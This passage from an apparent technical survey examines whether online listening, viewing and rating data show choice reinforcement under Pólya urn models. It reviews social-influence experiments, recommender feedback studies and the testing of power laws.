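The free sample can distinguish reinforcement from settled taste because the company, rather than the household, decides who gets the coffee. In the two-item example, users who *choose* A first choose it again with probability 2/3 under both the urn and fixed tastes. If the site instead assigns the first item at random and the assignment counts as a click, users assigned A choose it next with probability 2/3 under the urn, but 1/2 if their tastes are fixed.

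The urn also predicts that the effect doesn't fade. Expected shares stay constant, so users assigned A continue to give it two thirds of their clicks on average. More generally, adding g clicks to an item with rating r out of a total T raises its expected long-run share from r/T to (r + g)/(T + g). An experiment can therefore test both whether early advantage matters and whether its effect has the size and duration the urn predicts.

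Without an experiment, the order of clicks gives some evidence if the popularity exponent β differs from 1. Consider users who click three times, twice on one item and once on the other. Under any distribution of fixed tastes, the single click comes last exactly a third of the time. Under reinforcement with r0 = 1, it comes last 29% of the time at β = 2 and 33.6% of the time at β = 0.9. Distinguishing 33.6% from a third would take over 200,000 users with three clicks each, though fewer users would be enough if their histories were longer.

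A clear effect of order rules out fixed tastes, but tastes that change without reinforcement can also produce one. A listener who goes through a jazz phase and then a folk phase produces long runs of each, even if earlier plays have no effect on later ones.

A change in the recommendations can also help distinguish reinforcement from settled taste. Suppose an artist has 30 of a user's 100 plays, and the site promotes the artist until the user has played 20 more of their songs. If the user's tastes are fixed, the artist should get 30% of plays after the promotion ends. Under the urn model, the artist should get 50/120, or about 42%. But sites tend to promote artists to people who are already starting to like them, so a higher share afterward is weak evidence of reinforcement. Random assignment removes this problem, but most experiments that use it study crowds rather than individual users.

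### Songs in parallel worlds

When a crowd shares one urn, its chart has only one history, the same problem as with each web page in Golder and Huberman's tag data. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) got around this in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* by creating several charts. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly from a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by unknown bands to listen to, rate and download.

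In each of two experiments, the website randomly assigned about 1,400 people to an independent group that saw no download counts, and about 700 to each of eight "worlds". People in a world saw how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. All counts started at zero. Tastes were the same across worlds apart from sampling error, so any further difference in downloads between worlds had to come from people influencing each other.

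The first experiment showed the songs in a grid, in a random order for each person. The second listed them by number of downloads. In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent group, and a song's market share differed more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. Both effects were larger in the second experiment. The best songs, as judged by the independent group, never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible.

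This is strong evidence that early choices can change later ones, but weaker evidence about the long run. The median participant listened to one song and downloaded none, and each world ended with an average of only 17 downloads per song in the first experiment and 21 in the second, though Salganik and colleagues report that inequality and the differences between worlds had become fairly stable by then. The comparison between the two experiments is less secure than the comparisons within them, because participants weren't randomly assigned between the experiments. Women and girls made up 36% of participants in the first and 74% in the second.

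In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), a study with 12,207 participants, Salganik and Watts let a chart of songs build up and then inverted it, so that the most popular song appeared last with the lowest count and the least popular appeared first with the highest. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs recovered their popularity.

Van de Rijt reanalysed both studies in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (2019). Salganik and Watts had swapped the download counts within 24 pairs of songs, and in 20 of those pairs the inversion favoured the worse song. The worse song's advantage shrank in all 20 pairs, in both inverted worlds. Among the second half of participants, the song that had originally ranked first beat the one that had ranked last by 99 downloads to 58 in one world and by 75 to 74 in the other. Van de Rijt counts both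 as recoveries, although the second is practically a tie.

For the 2006 study, van de Rijt compared the ranking of songs in each world with their ranking in the independent group. The table shows the rank correlations averaged over the eight worlds. The benchmark is the correlation we would expect in the second half if nobody had seen any counts.

| | First half of downloads | Second half of downloads | Benchmark |
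|---|---|---|---|
| Songs in a grid | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Songs listed by popularity | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

The correlation rose in 15 of the 16 worlds. Van de Rijt concludes that the correction was nearly complete. That is fair for the grid, but only about half of the gap closed in the ranked list, which is more like a real chart.

The two readings of the 2006 data are compatible. Good songs can rank above bad ones in every world while their market shares differ a lot between worlds.

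### One extra vote, one extra donation

Real sites offer larger samples. In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) ran an experiment on a news site where users vote comments up or down. Over five months they manipulated the ratings of 101,281 comments, according to MIT News. They randomly gave some comments an up-vote as soon as they appeared, others a down-vote, and the rest neither. The false up-vote made a positive vote 32% more likely and raised final scores by 25% on average.

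The false down-vote had no clear effect on final scores. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* explains that comments given a false down-vote attracted more down-votes than untouched ones, but also more up-votes, as if users were correcting an unfair score. A two-colour urn doesn't describe this behaviour, because an extra ball of either colour reinforces that colour in the same way.

An extra vote may also draw attention to a comment without changing anyone's opinion of it. Taylor (2013) reports in a *Science* paper on social influence bias that the false votes increased voting. But the proportion of up-votes also changed within groups of users, so changed opinions were at least part of the effect.

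In 2014, van de Rijt, Kang and colleagues published four experiments in which they gave people or projects a random early success. *Success really does breed success, unique online experiments find* (2014) gives the results:

| Site | Random advantage | Later success | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kickstarter | A donation to a new project | At least one further donation | 39% | 70% |
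| Epinions | A positive rating of a product review | A "very helpful" rating within two weeks | 77% | 90% |
| Wikipedia | An award for a productive editor | At least one more award within five months | 31% | 40% |
| Change.org | 12 signatures on a petition | At least one more signature | 52% | 66% |

Larger donations from the researchers didn't bring proportionally more donations from others. Kickstarter projects that received four donations from the researchers later collected 8.16 times as many donations as projects that received none, but only 1.91 times as many as projects that received one. The difference between one and four wasn't statistically significant, and the researchers' donations didn't change how many projects reached their funding goal.

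The petition result was also fragile, because the difference between the two groups' averages, 2.32 and 1.74 further signatures, could easily be due to chance. Van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues (2016), in *Success-Breeds-Success in Collective Political Behavior*, therefore posted 400 petitions of their own about economic inequality, and volunteers signed each one 5, 23, 41 or 59 times at the start. Excluding people who signed more than one of them, the petitions collected an average of 0.47, 0.51, 0.62 and 0.81 further signatures, respectively.

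The effect was real but tiny. It took about 150 initial signatures to attract one more. In an urn with a negligible initial weight, petitions that started with 59 signatures would attract about 12 times as many new ones as petitions that started with 5. The actual ratio was 1.7. An urn can reproduce this ratio only if every petition has an initial weight of about 70 signatures in addition to its actual signatures, and reinforcement is then too weak to matter for petitions that attract so few new signatures.

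The study was designed to exclude feedback from the site's homepage, where more people see popular petitions. None of the petitions studied came close to being popular enough to appear there.

### Does a false lead last?

Van de Rijt argues that an inferior option can keep its lead only if the next person's chance of choosing it is at least as large as its share of past choices. In terms of the response function, this means π(x) ≥ x. A Pólya urn with equally appealing items only just meets this condition. The table shows some points on the response function that van de Rijt calculates from earlier experiments.

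| Experiment | Past choices for the promoted option | Later choices for it |
|---|---|---|
| Judging lines, after others all give the same wrong answer | 100% | 37% |
| The same, after one person gives the right answer | 87.5% | 9% |
| Guessing which of two urns a ball came from | 90% | 77% |
| Petitions with over a million signatures against under 100 | 99% | 52% |
| Rating two identical wines | 100% | 66% |
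| Kickstarter, four donations against none | 100% | 89% |
| Kickstarter, four donations against one | 80% | 66% |

Every point lies below the line π(x) = x, but for Kickstarter this partly depends on the initial weight we give each project. The urn requires a positive initial weight, so even a project with no donations has a share above zero. With an initial weight of one donation, the urn predicts 5/6 (83%) for four donations against none and 5/7 (71%) for four against one. The observed figures, 89% and 66%, are close enough to these that they don't rule out proportional reinforcement. The million-signature petitions do rule it out, at least for any reasonable initial weight.

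Van de Rijt also ran a new experiment, large enough for the choices to settle. Online workers chose between two options in each of seven pairs, such as two wallpapers or two pieces of music. When workers saw no counts of earlier choices, between 31% and 41% chose the less popular option, A. Another group of about 3,450 saw counts that started at 100 to 138 for A and 7 to 9 for B, which gave A about 93% of the apparent choices at the start.

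The first hundred participants chose A about half the time. Later participants chose it less often, and B overtook A in all seven pairs. A averaged 39% of choices over the whole experiment, compared with 37% in the group that saw no counts.

B's recovery isn't enough to reject proportional reinforcement, because Gottfried and Grosskinsky showed that at β = 1 the more appealing item eventually overcomes any head start. But that item then takes nearly all the choices, whereas here A kept about the share it had without any counts. The early choices don't fit proportional reinforcement either. If the starting counts were the balls in an urn, and A had the appeal the other group's choices imply, about 89% of people would have chosen A at first.

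The data fit better with the rule in which people copy a random past choice with probability c and otherwise follow their own taste. By a rough calculation, c is about 1/4, which gives A 40% of all choices, close to the actual 39%. With this c, the gap between the counts and people's tastes halves when the number of choices grows by a factor of only about 2.5, so a false lead fades quickly.

Everyone in this experiment could see both options. In another version, which about 550 people took part in, they could choose only what earlier participants had chosen. The program picked two earlier participants at random for each new one. If both had chosen the same option, the program recorded that option automatically and drew again for the person. If they had chosen differently, the person decided between the two. Let q be the probability that someone with a real choice picks A. Then

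$$\pi(x)=x^2+2q\,x(1-x),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi(x)-x=(2q-1)\,x(1-x).$$

This is exactly a Pólya urn when q = 1/2. A eventually loses if q is below 1/2 and takes over if q is above 1/2.

In five pairs, A got between 35% and 43% of the choices. In the other two, it got 54% and 55%, and van de Rijt concludes that those two locked in on the inferior option. The evidence is weak, since with 550 people, 54% is less than two standard errors above 50%. Lock-in would also be very slow, because at these rates B's share would halve only after the number of choices had grown about 15,000-fold in one pair and 900-fold in the other.

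Still, this version is closest to a recommender, which decides what people see. When people can see every option, they give popularity little weight. But if options are shown in proportion to their popularity and are equally appealing, people's choices follow the urn rule even if nobody wants to copy anyone.

### Experiments on a person's own past

The experiments on songs, comments and petitions randomize what *other people* appear to have chosen, so they test the crowd loop. They can't show whether a listener's tenth play of a band makes an eleventh more likely. The experiment that gave awards to random Wikipedia editors comes closer, because it randomizes an individual's own success, but later awards also depend on what other editors think of the recipient.

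In *How success breeds success*, Descamps, Ke and Page (2022) used random variation in people's success at a laboratory task to isolate the effect of an early success on later ones. But people who succeed may gain confidence or learn about their ability, and neither has much to do with choosing a song.

Psychologists have studied the effect of choices on liking more directly. In Jack Brehm's 1956 experiment, people rated household products, chose one of two that they had rated similarly, and then rated everything again. Ratings tended to rise for the chosen product and fall for the rejected one. In 2010 Chen and Risen pointed out that this can happen even if nobody's preferences change. First ratings are imprecise, so someone who slightly prefers one of the two products is more likely both to choose it and to rate it higher the second time. The urn model has the same identification problem,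 but with a history of choices instead of a single one.

Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan, also in 2010, avoided this problem by making the choice blind. Their participants believed they were choosing between holiday destinations that flashed by too quickly to read, but no destinations had appeared. Participants later rated the destination they had supposedly chosen more highly, but not when a computer had chosen for them. A person's own past choice can raise liking, at least slightly. The experiment doesn't measure how the effect builds up over hundreds of choices, which is what β describes.

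A music site could measure this by assigning plays at random. Suppose some listeners with 1,000 past plays are assigned 10 songs by an artist they have never played, and the site then stops recommending that artist to them. If the urn's total initial weight is small and assigned plays count as much as chosen ones, the urn model predicts about 10 more plays of that artist among each listener's next 1,000. A listener with fixed tastes who already knew the whole catalogue would play the artist almost never.

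Real listeners don't know the whole catalogue, so they may play more of an artist's songs just because the first assigned song introduced them to the artist. To test for this, the site would have to vary the number of assigned plays. If 5, 10 and 20 songs led to roughly 5, 10 and 20 later plays, that would support proportional reinforcement. If one song had nearly the same effect as 20, discovery would be the better explanation.

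## What listening, viewing and rating data show

The Pólya urn predicts how one person's choices spread over a catalogue, so the most direct test uses records of how often each listener played each artist, which music sites keep. Film sites are less useful because a user normally rates a film only once, however often they watch it. Film data can show how popularity is distributed across films and activity across users, but the urn models don't predict activity. In the many-user model of Bellina and colleagues, for example, everyone clicks about equally often.

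### Fitting the many-user model to Last.fm

Last.fm logs what its members play, including in other music software. Bellina and colleagues used the Music Listening Histories Dataset, which contains more than 27 billion of these plays. *Before They Were Cool* (2026) studies whether early fans abandon artists who become popular. It uses a cleaned version of the dataset with the histories of 594,415 users, collected around 2013.

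Bellina and colleagues drew random samples of 1,000 to 5,000 users and kept only the 500 or 1,000 most popular artists. They set β = 1 because the ratings spanned several orders of magnitude, and r0 = 1/(N(M − 1)) because the artists' popularity did too. They then simulated as many clicks per user as the average in the data, and chose the similarity exponent α that best reproduced the real distributions.

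| Users | Artists | Fitted α | R² for ratings | R² for similarity between users | R² for popularity | R² for popularity, plain urn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 | 1.74 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 1.78 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| 5,000 | 1,000 | 1.98 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.59 | 0.29 |

An R² of 1 means the model matches the data exactly, and 0 means it does no better than always predicting the average. The table gives adjusted values, which include a penalty for extra variables.

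Bellina and colleagues conclude that the results point to collaborative filtering on Last.fm and measure its strength. They acknowledge discrepancies and attribute them to factors the model leaves out, such as friendships on the site and personal preferences.

The high R² for ratings is weak evidence. Suppose 90% of all shares fall in the lowest tenfold range, 9% in the next, 0.9% in the next and 0.09% in the highest. A model that got the two lower ranges right but predicted no shares in the two higher ones would have an R² of 0.9999, although it would miss every listener's favourite artist. Comparing logarithms would avoid this problem, but Bellina and colleagues don't say whether they did. Also, any urn with many items and a small total initial weight gives a slope near −1 for small shares, so matching that part of the curve doesn't test the links between users.

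The model does worse on popularity, which is more uneven in real data than the model can reproduce. The fitted model does better than the plain urn, but the plain urn is the model with α = ∞, so a freely chosen α should be able to do at least as well.

The model's fit to artist popularity also gets worse when the sample grows from 2,000 to 5,000 users while the number of artists stays at 1,000, probably because chance differences between users average out in the model. For independent urns, the standard deviation of popularity relative to its mean falls by 37% between these two samples. Real popularity should not even out this way, because some artists appeal to more people than others, which the model ignores.

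### What the fitted α measures

The value of α may depend on how many users a researcher samples, so it may not describe Last.fm itself. Simulated users can influence each other only if they are in the sample, so adding users adds influence, and α may have to rise to compensate.

A rough calculation supports this. Suppose that one user has clicked once and nobody else has clicked yet. With such a small r0, this user's similarity to each of the others is about $1/\sqrt{M}$. Relative to the user's own history, the others therefore have a total weight of about

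$$N M^{-\alpha/2}.$$

This comes to 4.5, 4.3 and 5.4 for the three fits. If α had stayed at 1.74 in the largest sample, the value there would have been about 12. α seems to rise by about the amount needed to keep this early influence steady, but three fits are too few to prove this.

Users who haven't clicked yet have equal weight on every artist, so copying them means picking an artist at random. Other users' influence therefore has little to do with similar tastes. At least early on, α mostly controls how much users explore before they settle. A value near 2 from a few thousand users can't be applied to a whole site.

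If the urn model is right, keeping only the top artists also makes listeners appear to explore less than they do. Under the model, a user's plays of any fixed set of K artists follow a smaller urn, with the same r0 for each artist but a total initial weight of only K r0. For example, if a top-500 artist gets 6% of a user's plays and the top 500 together get 20%, that artist's share is 30% in the trimmed data.

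Last.fm users aren't typical listeners. *Project Qualia* (2026), which studied a sample of heavy Last.fm users, found that the Korean band BTS and related acts accounted for 5.7% of the data, much of it from 356 people (3.8% of the sample). A small group of fans can therefore make an artist look widely popular in play counts.

### Estimating the response function from choices

In *A Statistical Framework for Learning Preferences from the Past*, Sadhukhan, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) estimate the response function directly instead of assuming β = 1. Their model has two options. If the first option makes up a share x of a user's past choices, the user chooses it next with probability h(x), where h can be any function that never decreases. Choices can also be weighted, for example by the amount of money spent.

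To estimate h, the method groups all the moments at which users had the same past share and calculates how often they chose the first option next. If these frequencies fall as the share rises, it merges neighbouring groups until the frequencies no longer fall. Suppose users with a past share of 0.5 choose the first option 55% of the time in 100 observations, and users with a share of 0.6 choose it 50% of the time in 200 observations. The method assigns both groups the weighted average, 51.7%.

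This flexibility makes the estimate converge slowly. Its error shrinks as $N^{-1/3}$ for N users, so halving the error takes eight times as many users. In simulations with a known response function, the confidence sets contained the true value about as often as they should.

Sadhukhan and colleagues applied the method to 20 million ratings from 138,493 users of MovieLens, a film recommendation site. They treated each rated film as a choice between two genres, such as comedy and romance, and left out films that belonged to both. They estimated h from each user's 11th to 15th choices and tested the estimate on the 16th to 20th.

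For four pairs of genres, the estimated probabilities differed from the later frequencies by 0.019 to 0.031 on average. Weighting each choice by the user's star score didn't improve the predictions. The first row below gives the reported estimates for comedy against romance, with 76,094 users. The other two rows are rough fits to those five points.

| Past share of comedies | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
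|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance that the next film is a comedy | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Pólya urn with initial weights of 2.5 and 0.9 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Power rule with β = 0.74 and comedy 25% more appealing | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.80 |

The estimated curve is flatter overall than the proportional line h(x) = x. Users with few comedies choose more of them than their past share implies, and users with many choose fewer. This could reflect reinforcement weaker than proportional, but it isn't enough to reject the Pólya urn, because after only 10 to 14 choices the initial weights still pull every user towards the same value. The urn in the table, which starts with more weight on comedy and has β = 1, produces a curve nearly as flat as the one for β = 0.74.

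Longer histories could separate these two explanations. After 200 choices, the urn's curve would have a slope of 0.98 instead of 0.78, while the curve for β = 0.74 wouldn't change. Neither fits well, since both miss some of the estimates by about four percentage points or more. Part of the mismatch may come from assuming that all users are alike. Fixed tastes would also produce a rising curve, so the method can predict choices without showing that earlier choices caused later ones.

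### How popularity spreads on other sites

Beguerisse Díaz, Porter and Onnela (2009), in *Competition for Popularity in Bipartite Networks*, studied about 100 million ratings of 17,770 videos on Netflix, from 1998 to 2005. For each day, they fitted the fraction of videos with at least k ratings by a power law with an exponential cutoff,

$$F(k)\propto k^{-a}e^{-bk}.$$

On 26 August 2003, a was 0.66 and the cutoff began at around 140 ratings. The number of ratings per user followed the same kind of curve, with a = 0.98.

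Below the cutoff, a = 0.66 corresponds to a density with slope −1.66. This is steeper than the slope near −1 for a user's shares in a Pólya urn, but shallower than Simon's model allows. Simon's model assumes a constant rate of new items per rating, which doesn't fit Netflix, whose catalogue grew much more slowly than the number of ratings. The slope comparison is only rough, because including a cutoff tends to lower the fitted exponent.

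Beguerisse Díaz and colleagues assume that, with probability q, a new rating goes to a video chosen in proportion to the number of ratings it already has, and otherwise to a video chosen at random. They fitted this model to the data for 2000 and found q ≈ 0.98, which they interpret to mean that popularity guides about 98% of decisions to rate a video. The model reproduced both the final distribution of ratings and its growth during the year, which is a stronger test than matching the final distribution alone. But it treats all videos as equally appealing, so the 98% also includes any tendency of good or well-advertised films to keep attracting viewers.

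About 70% of Netflix users rated several videos at once after days of inactivity, so the order of ratings often differs from the order of viewing. This may also be a problem for the MovieLens estimates of h.

Lu, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Empirical Analysis of the Online Rating Systems*, tested proportional growth more directly. They divided the number of new ratings each item received by the number it would get if new ratings were proportional to old ones. If growth is proportional, this ratio should be about 1 for every item.

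| Site | Rarely rated items | Often rated items |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon books, over 30 days | 0.36 (up to 3 ratings) | 2 (over 10 ratings) |
| Stack Overflow posts marked as favourites, over 7 days | 0.27 (up to 3) | 3 (over 30) |

Popular items thus gained more than their proportional share. If this came from the power rule, β would be well above 1. For Amazon, it would be about 1.5 if the often rated books had 25 times as many ratings as the rarely rated ones. But Chung and colleagues proved that in a growing catalogue, reinforcement that strong would eventually send nearly all repeat choices to a single book. Differences in age and appeal are a more plausible explanation, since many rarely rated books are old and forgotten, while the often rated ones include current bestsellers.

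Recommenders can favour popular items more than proportionally. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) examines a model from the streaming service Deezer, applied to Spotify playlists. The number of times a song was recommended rose with its frequency in the training data, with a slope of about 1.8. If both axes are logarithmic, as seems likely, a song that appeared twice as often was recommended about 3.5 times as often. The Gini coefficient of recommendations across artists was 0.87. These figures measure what the system recommended, and listeners' choices could be less concentrated.

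### Popularity over the years

In *Modeling mutual feedback between users and recommender systems* (2015), Zeng, Yeung and colleagues compared the popularity of items in different periods on Netflix, Amazon and MovieLens. On all three sites, the most popular items took a growing share of choices and the long tail shrank. All three used recommenders, and Zeng and colleagues suggest that long-term feedback from recommendations contributes to the trend.

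In a Pólya urn that everyone shares, popularity eventually settles, and in Simon's model the distribution of counts keeps the same shape, so a lasting rise in inequality fits neither model well. Such a rise could come from reinforcement with β above 1, new items that few people try, or a change in who uses the site. The data include no similar site without a recommender for comparison.

Zeng and colleagues also simulated the feedback with item–item collaborative filtering, starting from samples of real data. At each step, a recommended item replaced the oldest one in each user's history. The table shows the Gini coefficient of popularity when users always followed the recommendations.

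| | Original data | Similarity formula that favours popular items | Formula that favours rare items |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.31 |
| Netflix | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.28 |

The same general method can therefore increase or reduce inequality, depending on how it corrects for popularity. The order of the changes also matters. After the first formula had concentrated choices on a few items, switching to the second only partly reversed the effect, because items that had lost all their users were no longer in the recommender's data and could not be suggested.

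### Testing for a power law

Many curves look straight on a log-log plot, especially over a short range. One common alternative to a power law is the log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve. Its slope on such a plot changes gradually, so part of it can easily look straight. Another is the stretched exponential, in which the fraction of values above k is $e^{-(k/K)^c}$, where K sets the scale and c is between 0 and 1. At c = 1 it becomes an ordinary exponential.

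Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, recommend three steps.

1. Estimate the exponent γ and the value $x_{\min}$ above which the power law holds. For n continuous values above $x_{\min}$, the most likely exponent is

$$\gamma=1+\frac{n}{\sum_i \ln(x_i/x_{\min})}.$$

2. Measure the largest gap between the fitted curve and the data, using cumulative distributions. Then simulate many datasets from the fitted power law, fit each one in the same way, and count how often its gap is larger than the real one. If this happens in 10% of cases or fewer, reject the power law.
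3. Compare how probable the data are under the power law and under alternatives such as the log-normal. If the difference is small enough to be due to chance, the data can't separate them.

Fitting a straight line to a histogram is much less reliable than using the formula above. Clauset and colleagues simulated 10,000 values from a power law with an exponent of 2.5. Straight-line fits to two kinds of histogram gave 1.39 and 1.19, while the formula gave 2.50. They also warn that a high R² isn't evidence for a power law, because other distributions can produce a high R² too.

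They then tested 24 real datasets that researchers had suspected of following power laws. Seven failed the second step, including one day of AOL customers' visits to websites, the same type of data that Huberman and Adamic used as evidence for Simon's mechanism. A log-normal fitted those visits significantly better than a power law. Of the 17 that passed, only the word counts in *Moby Dick* gave convincing support for a power law over all the alternatives.

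Few studies of music, films and books come close to this standard.

| Study | Reported distribution | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Bellina and colleagues | Last.fm ratings similar to the model's | R² |
| Beguerisse Díaz and colleagues | Netflix: power law with a cutoff | Modified version of the Clauset fitting method, with no comparison of alternatives |
| Lu and colleagues | Amazon and Stack Overflow users: power law with a cutoff | Same |

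The Stack Overflow result can't be right as printed, because the cutoff has the wrong sign. With that sign, the fraction of users with at least k favourites rises once k exceeds about 1,400, but this fraction can't increase with k.

*Anchoring Bias in Online Voting* (Yang, Zhang and Zhou, 2012) reports stretched exponentials in an earlier MovieLens dataset with about a million ratings. The exponent c was 0.69 for ratings per film and 0.92 for ratings per user, so the distribution for users is close to an ordinary exponential. The paper estimates c by fitting a straight line to transformed data, a method with the same weakness as the usual plots for power laws. The dataset also leaves out anyone who rated fewer than 20 films, which changes the shape of the curve.

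*Unveiling the Listener Structure Underlying K-pop's Global Success* (2025) compared a power law with other distributions for listeners' play counts in several countries between 2013 and 2019. The power law fitted better than an exponential in Finland in all three years tested and in the United States in 2019, but in these cases it fitted neither clearly better nor clearly worse than a log-normal.

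Testing a user's shares in a Pólya urn requires a different formula, because the one above assumes an exponent greater than 1 and no upper limit. Neither assumption holds for shares in the urn, which also depend on each other. A better test would calculate the probability of each user's full set of play counts under the urn and compare it with the probability under other distributions of taste. This would use the height of the curve and the top shares as well as the slope.

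### Star scores are a different kind of data

The number of people who rate a film measures its popularity, while the stars they give it show their opinion. A power law in one doesn't imply a power law in the other. With only five possible scores, a power law for stars wouldn't be heavy-tailed in any useful sense.

Wang (2023), in *Is Human Culture Locked by Evolution?*, claims that star scores follow Zipf's law, with most films getting low scores and only a few getting high ones. Wang treats this as common knowledge and doesn't test it. If the frequency of each score from 1 to 5 were proportional to 1/score, the average score would be 2.19. In the MovieLens data of Yang and colleagues, the average is 3.58. Only 97 of the 3,952 films had more than ten ratings and an average below 2, so the claim also fails when each film counts equally.

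Wang's evidence is ZeroMat, an algorithm that predicts star scores about as well as a standard method while using no past data except the maximum score. Wang concludes that culture drifts into a "lock-state" in which history is irrelevant to predicting taste. This is almost the opposite of an urn model's lock-in, where early history decides the outcome. A simpler explanation for ZeroMat's accuracy is that scores vary little, so a reasonable guess is often close.

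In a second paper, *Evolution of the Online Rating Platform Data Structures*, Wang (2023) tries to derive the scores from a Poisson process, in which events occur independently at some rate. But Wang writes Zipf's law as P(k)/P(j) = k/j, which makes five stars five times as common as one. This reversed version gives an average of 3.67, close to the real one, but contradicts the claim that most scores are low.

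A single Poisson rate can't satisfy the equation, because the ratio of two-star to one-star scores requires a rate of 4 and the ratio of three-star to two-star scores requires 4.5. Wang therefore gives each score its own rate and time. With so many free parameters, the model can match almost any set of five frequencies, and two runs of the solver gave different answers. Wang doesn't fit the model to actual ratings, so the result shows only that the equations have solutions.

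Star scores contain evidence that order matters. Yang and colleagues compared each user's sequence of scores with a random reordering of it, after adjusting for the user's and the films' averages. More than 70% of users tended to follow a high score with another high one, or a low score with another low one, compared with under 50% after reordering. The same comparison on the artists in a listening history would test whether plays are exchangeable, as they would be under either a Pólya urn or fixed tastes.
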